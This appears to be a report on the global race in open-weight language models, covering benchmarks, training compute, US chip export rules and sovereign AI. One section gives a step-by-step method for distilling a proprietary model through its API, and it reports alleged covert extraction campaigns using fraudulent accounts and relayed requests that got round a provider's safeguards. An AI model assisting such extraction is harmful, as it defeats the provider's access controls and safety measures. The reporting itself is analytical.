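Sarvam's stronger argument is price. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens, an introductory offer that runs until the end of 2026. The post on X gave the price as $0.15, against $0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The $0.15 seems to be an average over three input tokens for every output token, a common way to quote a single price, since the output price alone is about $0.28 at roughly 90 rupees to the dollar. If the Google figure is the same kind of average, Google's model costs more than five times as much as Sarvam's, at least while the offer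 lasts.

The upgraded model is also cheap to host. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on one workstation graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, whereas the compressed Large 4 needs four data-centre GPUs.

Sarvam built its own test for Indian languages. It wrote 110 prompts in English, on general conversation, science, mathematics and coding, and translated each into 22 Indian languages, both in the language's own script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. Sarvam used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam-105B won 90% of these comparisons on average, and 84% of those on science, mathematics and coding.

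The test covers far more languages than most, and by including Latin script it reflects how people actually write. But Sarvam designed it, an AI model judged the answers, and the prompts were originally in English, so it may miss questions that only someone living in India would think to ask. The 90% figure is also for the original model, but Sarvam repeats it on its page for the November version, along with the original's mathematics scores.

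Sarvam's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives it another advantage in these languages, and this one is easier to verify. Customers pay by the token, and tokenizers designed mainly for English break words in many Indian scripts into many small pieces. Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 languages and reports that it needs fewer tokens per word than other open-source tokenizers, especially for less widely used languages such as Odia and Santali. If a rival's tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for the same Odia text, the rival's customers pay twice as much at the same price per token.

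Most Indians who use AI still use foreign products. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026 and Google's Gemini had 229 million. Sarvam said in July that it handled more than two million conversations a day.

Sarvam also wants to compete with the leading models. At its developer conference in July 2026, it announced a model with more than a trillion parameters for coding, cybersecurity and scientific research, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar expected it within six months, by the end of January 2027. Nobody can compare it with Large 4 or the Chinese models until it comes out.

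India's other main developer of open-weight models is BharatGen, a government-funded group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In February 2026 it presented Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that covers the same 22 languages. Param2 is less than a fifth of the size of Sarvam-105B, so it is better suited to narrow public services than to competing with large general models.

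### China

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3 much more later-stage training, and released the weights on 4 November 2026 under its own licence. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The extra training helped most with long tasks that require using tools. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, collected Artificial Analysis's results for both versions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose from 13% to 67%, the highest of any model, open or proprietary. On CyberGym-E2E, it rose from 58% to 95%. On research-level physics problems, it rose only from 23% to 25%.

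Moonshot's own results show the same pattern. On its Kimi blog, the company reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It reports that K3.1 Pro beat both models on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding, and on the analysis of financial documents. But K3.1 Pro scored only 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out scientific research tasks, against 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for Astra. Moonshot took some of these scores from other sources, so the models were not all tested under the same conditions.

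Whether K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model depends on how much weight a test gives to science. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Four days later, on version 5 of the index, K3.1 Pro scored 46, Astra 57 and Opus 5.5 still 58.

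The weights that Artificial Analysis gives to each test show where the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 come from:

- Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index. K3.1 Pro scored 34% in Artificial Analysis's run and Opus 5.5 scored 59%, which adds almost 4 points to the gap.
- HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions, makes up 10%. The scores were 37% and 68%, which adds about 3 points.
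- FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15%. K3.1 Pro scored at most 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%, which adds nearly 3 points.
- The physics benchmark CritPt makes up 10%. The scores were 45% and 61%, which adds between 1 and 2 points.

A software company might therefore find K3.1 Pro as good as the best proprietary models for some of its work, but a research laboratory would notice a large difference. The FrontierCode result gives even software companies reason for caution, because that test measures whether code is good enough for a maintainer to accept.

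K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's service, half the price of Opus 5.5. But as Willison points out, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, and it scored 55 on version 5 of the index, nine points more than K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million output tokens to complete the older index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and the extra tokens add to the cost of using it. Customers who need a downloadable model have other reasons to choose K3.1 Pro, but those who only want a cheap API may do better with a proprietary model.

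The other Chinese models are well behind on this index, so China's place near the frontier depends, for now, on Moonshot. On 27 October, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both with 32 points. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. The release of K3.1 Pro's weights narrowed the gap between the best proprietary model and the best downloadable one from 26 points to 12.

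In the results above, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does better than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on FrontierCode and in cybersecurity, but worse on Terminal-Bench. Neither is good at scientific work. DeepSeek's 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science was the best score of any open-weight model at the time.

Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models as open weights, in sizes suited to anything from a phone to a data centre, but has kept several of the largest proprietary. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, its Qwen 3.8 Max scored 51%, compared with 61% for GLM-5.3 and 62% for the preview of Mistral Large 4. Mistral compiled these figures, and Franzen warns that the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses each model's best set-up, shows different results. Qwen's smaller models matter more to other developers, who often build their own models from them.

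### The United States

American companies make the best proprietary models, but their open-weight models trail the Chinese ones. The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and is about the same size as Large 4. Raschka compared it with other models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Ergo scored 323, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, and the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, 368. Ergo is therefore 14 points behind K3.1 Pro, which is 31 points behind Fable 5.2.

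Ergo also weakens Mistral's claim that Large 4 is the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The claim was fair for coding in October, when the American models in Mistral's charts scored in single figures on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It was doubtful for general ability even then, because the preview of Large 4 had only tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Ergo now leads all American open-weight models, including Meta's, so it has probably overtaken Large 4 too, unless Mistral's last weeks of training improved the model much more than its coding results suggest.

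A buyer also learns little from a general score. Muse Spark Open and the preview of Large 4 had the same index score, but Muse Spark Open solved 6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and the preview solved 28%. Meta also sells access to a stronger model, Muse Wonder, at the same price as Claude Opus 5.5.

Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. It takes in speech as well as text and images, which no open model of this size had done before, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). The company acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available. As Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* explains, it is betting that businesses would rather have a model they can adapt to their own data, and it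 sells a service for doing so.

Few businesses could run the full Inkling themselves, because even the compressed version needs 600 gigabytes of GPU memory. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters. When compressed, it needs 180 gigabytes and fits on one of Nvidia's largest GPUs.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are older and smaller. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but only about 5 billion active ones, so it is fast, and it fits on a single data-centre GPU. Both models have an Apache 2.0 licence. They are far behind the 2026 models in ability, but gpt-oss-120b beat Sarvam-105B on SWE-bench Verified with half as many active parameters.

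Reflection AI, another American start-up, announced Beam in early October 2026. Beam scored 44% on DeepSWE, but in Mistral's charts it came last on FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and the Cyber Index. Mistral had an interest in picking tests that suited its own model, though Reflection AI reported the same 44% in its announcement and also showed GLM-5.3 well ahead of Beam.

### South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

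The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, so no model from these three countries tested by early October 2026 scored higher. Developers in these countries mostly have goals other than topping the rankings.

In South Korea, LG AI Research published K-EXAONE around New Year 2026. It has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and works in Korean, English and four other languages. SK Telecom and Upstage released large models at about the same time, as part of a government competition to build a national model.

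Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights and training code and documented the training data, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on. Outsiders can't do this with models from Mistral, Moonshot or Amazon. The training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh.

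In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has released Falcon models since 2023, many of them small enough to run on a laptop. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematical reasoning, in September 2025. They built it on a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second version, released in January 2026, uses the university's own base model.

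### How the models compare

The table groups the main models by what they compete with. It leaves out Beam and Muse Spark Open because their results above aren't good enough for any of the three groups.

| Group | Model | Country | Where it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Terminal tasks, cybersecurity, office work | Science; 12 points behind the leader on version 5 of the Intelligence Index |
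| Leading among open-weight models | GLM-5.3 | China | Coding | Cybersecurity; 26 points behind on the same index |
| Leading among open-weight models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Cybersecurity, FrontierCode | Science; also 26 points behind |
| Leading among open-weight models | Ergo | United States | Best American open-weight model on the Progress Index | About six months behind the frontier |
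| Leading among open-weight models | Mistral Large 4 | France | Coding with few tokens, low price | General ability; lost 22 to 78 to Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Competitive in a niche | Sarvam-105B-1711 | India | Indian languages, price, runs on one card | Matches only small proprietary models, on its maker's own tests |
| Competitive in a niche | Param2 | India | Indian languages at a small size | Too small for demanding general work |
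| Competitive in a niche | Inkling | United States | Speech and image input, customisation | Its maker says stronger models exist |
| Competitive in a niche | gpt-oss-120b | United States | Speed, runs on one GPU | Dates from August 2025 |
| Competitive in a niche | K-EXAONE | South Korea | Korean | Below Large 4's preview on general ability |
| Competitive in a niche | Apertus | Switzerland | Open training data and code, many languages | Small, and dates from September 2025 |
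| Competitive in a niche | K2 Think | United Arab Emirates | Mathematical reasoning at a small size | Narrow; the first version depends on Qwen |

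## How developers with less computing power catch up

Open-weight developers often reach the level of an older proprietary model with a fraction of the computing power it required. Much of the saving comes from reusing methods that others have shown to work. Some probably comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic and the US government accuse Moonshot AI of distilling Claude covertly and on a very large scale, which Moonshot denies. The United States has begun to restrict the rented chips that Chinese developers rely on, so those developers may fall further behind in 2027.

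### How much less computing power they use

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six includes two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameter. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, on about 30 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

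Epoch AI lists the same figure in its May 2026 data, next to each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (open-weight) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (proprietary) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
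| GPT-5 (proprietary) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored about two points lower, with about an eleventh of the compute. This comparison is uncertain because Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and the 90% intervals for the scores of Kimi K2.5 (145.1 to 154.6) and GPT-5 (146.4 to 157.6) largely overlap. DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute, and that comparison is more reliable because Epoch has more confidence in the compute figures.

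General progress in training methods is too slow to explain savings this large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall by about 40% in six months, but Kimi K2.5 used over 90% less than GPT-5. The real saving may be smaller if the estimate for GPT-5 is too high or if Moonshot tuned its model to the benchmarks. Proprietary developers also differ widely in how much compute they use. On these figures, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute.

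The formula also leaves out the experiments run before the finished model is trained, many of which fail. The developer that goes first does most of this work, and those that follow can skip most of the experiments that failed.

### Methods, designs and data

Using published research is the shortcut that takes the fewest resources. OpenAI kept the training method of o1 secret, but DeepSeek developed its own and described it in a paper when it released R1, so every later developer could build on it. Moonshot took most of the architecture of its Kimi K2 models from DeepSeek-V3.

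Kimi K2.5 uses a mixture-of-experts architecture. A dense model with the same trillion parameters would have needed about 30 times as much compute to train on the same text, though it would probably also have been somewhat better. DeepSeek saved additional compute by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding the cost of earlier research.

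Better data also lets a model learn more from the same amount of computing power. For Kimi K2, Moonshot tested whether rewording texts helps a model learn the facts in them. A model trained ten times on the same texts answered 24% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 29% correctly.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no stronger model to learn from. The developer gives its model a problem that software can mark, such as a program that must pass a set of tests, and lets the model try it several times. In DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, each attempt i gets a reward r_i and then an "advantage":

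A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the steps of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need many tasks of the right difficulty. Later-stage training, which includes this kind of learning, can change a model greatly, as it did when Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

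A developer can also start from someone else's open-weight model, as the makers of K2 Think did, and skip the most expensive stage of training. However, the new model inherits many of the original's limits.

### Distillation step by step

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". When the teacher is another company's proprietary model, the process usually goes like this:

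1. The developer collects or writes a large number of prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the API and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the code or having a model grade the text.
4. It fine-tunes the student on what remains. For each token y in the teacher's answer, the software reduces −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the student gave to that token.

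A developer that has the teacher model's weights can train a better student model than one that relies on an API, which usually returns only the text the teacher generated. With the weights, the developer can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token and train the student to match all of them. If the teacher gave two words high probabilities, the student learns to do the same.

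The teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), developers have used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and DeepSeek had it grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grading helps most in fields where software cannot check the answers.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate. It objects to what it calls illicit distillation, a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit distillation ends and standard practice begins, and brought up Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement, in which the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

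### The accusations against Moonshot

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests focused on coding, data analysis and tool use.

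The US government also began making accusations after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) records allegations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model to build K3 and had used banned Nvidia chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, identified the Anthropic model as Claude Fable.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) went further, accusing seven Chinese developers and attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot then kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

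Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied the distillation accusations in an interview with Chinese state media, as Egypt Independent reported after the release of K3. The Chinese commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Chinese government also argued, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them.

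The timing argument is only partly convincing. Anthropic seems to have released Fable about five weeks before K3 came out, far too late for Fable to have shaped most of K3's training. But fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers can happen in the last few weeks, and a developer can switch teacher models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

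However, Anthropic's account doesn't fully support Kratsios's claim. Its September report describes campaigns against its Opus models and says Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

There is also some indirect evidence of distillation. When the British and American government AI institutes tested how well K3 could exploit security flaws, it scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this weakness, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, which leaves no answers for another model to learn from. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 much for security work. With further training, K3's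 next version did far better at finding and repairing software flaws.

Anthropic has given a detailed account of large-scale access to Claude by Moonshot, and it is in a good position to know who used its service. But it also competes with Moonshot, campaigns for tighter export controls, and has not published the logs that would let others check its account. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but it is much less certain that K3 owes its abilities mainly to Claude.

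### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves a developer. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these developers had collected, but it doesn't say how large the uplift was.

The clearest public measurement of how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using about 800,000 examples. The distilled model solved 73% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1 and 47% for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Distillation therefore helped this small model far more than reinforcement learning did. The result is weaker evidence about a model as large as K3, which can learn more without a teacher.

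Distillation is attractive because it costs little, but it cannot replace the rest of training. As a rough estimate, if the average answer in Moonshot's 23 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 46 billion tokens. At $20 per million, the output price of Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost about $900,000. But they would amount to less than 0.2% of the text Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot still had to build a model capable of learning from them.

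The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how strong the resulting model is. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than six times Moonshot's total, yet Moonshot has the stronger models.

Recent delays suggest that distillation matters at least to Z.ai. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before answering, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. The company also asks holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity.

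### Rented chips and public money

US export rules have long barred Nvidia's best chips from China, but Chinese developers could rent them in other countries. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot pieced together capacity from several cloud providers for Kimi K3. The chips included Nvidia's advanced Blackwell line, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. Even so, Moonshot said publicly in February 2026 that it was acutely short of computing power and appealed for more suppliers. MLex (2026) reported that the company was looking at ways to run its systems on Chinese chips.

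Elsewhere, governments pay for some of the computing. In 2025 the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs to Sarvam AI for six months, with a subsidy of about ₹99 crore (roughly $11 million). At 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, those GPUs could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is more than four times the training compute of Kimi K2.5, although Sarvam also needed the GPUs for experiments and a second model.

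Apertus's developers used a public supercomputer in Switzerland to train its larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula as before, this took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5, but the model is much weaker. Subsidised chips remove one obstacle, but a new developer still lacks the experience and data that Moonshot has built up. Apertus also had a different aim, since its developers used only training data that they could document.

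### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US Commerce Department cut off much of the access to rented computing power with a rule announced on 15 November. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export restrictions (BIS, 2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already required applicants for some chip export licences to list remote users with headquarters in China.

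Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

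"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. With that many, a developer would need about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take about two years.

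The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could therefore stay within it by renting smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected centres. That would be enough for experiments and for serving customers, but a large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly, and if the centres were linked, the limit would apply to their combined computing power.

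### Whether the catch-up can last

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI when it came out. If the lag grows by a month each month until the next major release, it averages 7.4 months over a six-month cycle and 10.4 months over a year-long one. Smaller upgrades and other developers' models would reduce both figures. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap for Chinese models at up to nine months, which is in the same range.

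Two other pressures make catching up harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the chip rule arrived while American developers were also clamping down on distillation, so Chinese companies are losing both shortcuts at once. The leading developers also keep using more compute. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a little over two years earlier. A follower can reach an old level of performance with relatively little compute, but to stay the same number of months behind, it has to increase its own compute as well.

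There are still good reasons to expect open-weight developers to keep trying to catch up with proprietary models. They can use published methods and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without access to Claude, and they can improve an existing model through later-stage training. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. China's chip industry is also growing quickly. Semafor reports that its profits rose by 2,850% in the first half of the year, though that doesn't prove its chips can replace Nvidia's for training.

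The rule also does not stop developers in France, India or the United States from buying chips. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot stalled, the best open-weight model would fall further behind proprietary models only until Ergo or a successor overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro. After that, the lag would depend less on Chinese access to chips than on whether companies such as Amazon and Mistral kept publishing their best models.

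## National control and dependence on foreign models

Most countries have no company that can train a model close to the frontier, so their businesses and governments use foreign ones. Downloading a foreign model's weights reduces this dependence. Whoever has a copy can keep using it, run it on domestic servers and adapt it, whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. But newer models will surpass the copy, and having it doesn't enable a country to train a better one.

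### Five kinds of control

Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. This control consists of at least five separate powers.

| Power | Foreign model through an API | Downloaded foreign model | What may still be foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running | Supplier or its government can end access | Yes | Replacement chips |
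| Decide where data goes | Only as far as the contract allows | Yes, on one's own servers | The cloud company, if the user rents servers |
| Inspect the model | Questions and answers only | Weights and internal calculations too | Knowledge of the training data |
| Change the model | Only in ways the supplier offers | Yes, by fine-tuning | Most of what the model has learned |
| Train its successor | No | No, though the weights are a starting point | Chips, data and experience |

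The first of these powers became a political issue in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline and objected that the order did not specify the security concerns behind it (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). An order like this cannot switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded. The United States could refuse to sell that company more chips, but the company's existing chips would keep working.

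The ability to train a successor model is the hardest to acquire, and even countries that have it depend on foreign hardware. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, but on Nvidia chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe’s Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China’s lead*). Sarvam AI also trains on Nvidia chips. The US government could cut off both companies' access to new ones.

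### The case for sovereign AI

Mistral presents Large 4 as a foundation for sovereign AI because customers can "own, customize, and control" it. Mistral also stresses that it can document the model's origin from the start of training to release. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that tested Large 4, values being able to adapt the model and run it for clients whose data must stay in a particular country.

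Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument, but the June shutdown showed that a proprietary supplier can withdraw a model at short notice, even when it does not want to. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that the episode increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports that some people in India responded by proposing a fund of $5 billion a year, while others called for the use of open-source models. Downloading a good open model can protect a country against a shutdown within days, but developing the ability to train its own takes years of investment.

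Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November that India could become a "digital colony", as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports. Under British rule, India exported cotton and imported cloth. Now, Raghavan said, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." In his account, foreign companies train their models on Indians' questions, the better models attract more Indian users, and those users supply more data.

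This cycle depends on the supplier training on its users' data, which many business contracts prohibit. The comparison with cotton is also imperfect, because India can still train its own models on data it has exported. Raghavan's point about importing intelligence is stronger, because if Indian companies only rent foreign models, the revenue and the experience of building them go abroad. Running a downloaded Chinese model in India would keep the data in the country but leave most of that experience in China.

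### The dispute over Sarvam's Token Factory

In the week of Raghavan's speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs models on GPUs in India and sells access to them through one API. In *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, Bordoloi (2026) counted eight models in the catalogue. Six were Chinese, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and one was Sarvam's own.

Many Indians were disappointed because they had expected Sarvam to build an alternative to such models, and the government had subsidised its computing power for that purpose. Bordoloi defends the company but concedes that public money is, in a way, subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. It is unclear whether Token Factory runs on any subsidised GPUs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that a company with public support must remain accountable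 for the technology it was expected to develop.

The defence is that Sarvam has to survive long enough to develop it. Bordoloi argues that income from hosting can pay for research, and that American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI run the same kind of business. But any competitor with GPUs can host the same models, so profits may be thin. Growth could also make Sarvam dependent on a Chinese supplier again. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it, and if the terms for K3.1 Pro are similar, a growing Token Factory would need Moonshot's consent.

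Token Factory increases Indian control for its customers, who can use a model close to the frontier without sending data abroad. Neither the Chinese nor the US government can switch off the copies. But the service adds nothing to India's ability to train a successor, which the subsidy was meant to build. The trillion-parameter model that Sarvam has promised will be a better test of the subsidy than the Token Factory catalogue.

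Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan put more of the blame on government policy. They cite the news site ThePrint, which analysed 304 grants of computing time. Sixteen grants to companies building large models accounted for ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, or 83%. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. In their view, India is backing a few companies without the surrounding industry of chips, applications and security products that would let others compete.

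Data held on Indian servers is not necessarily safe. Underground markets now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that host models, reportedly for about $1,000 per terabyte. This material can expose GitHub access tokens, browser cookies and the network addresses of banks' core systems. India has no mature security standard for such hosts, so a customer who wants control over data needs to know how well the host protects it as well as where the servers are.

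### American companies and Chinese models

The United States has the best proprietary models, but its companies also use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of three of them.

- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
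- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), these models made up 41% of downloads from the leading hosting site over the previous year. Downloads give only some indication of use, because a hosting company may serve millions of people from one download and other downloaded models may never be used.

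The chairs' main fear is dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that the models could be harder to remove than the equipment because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

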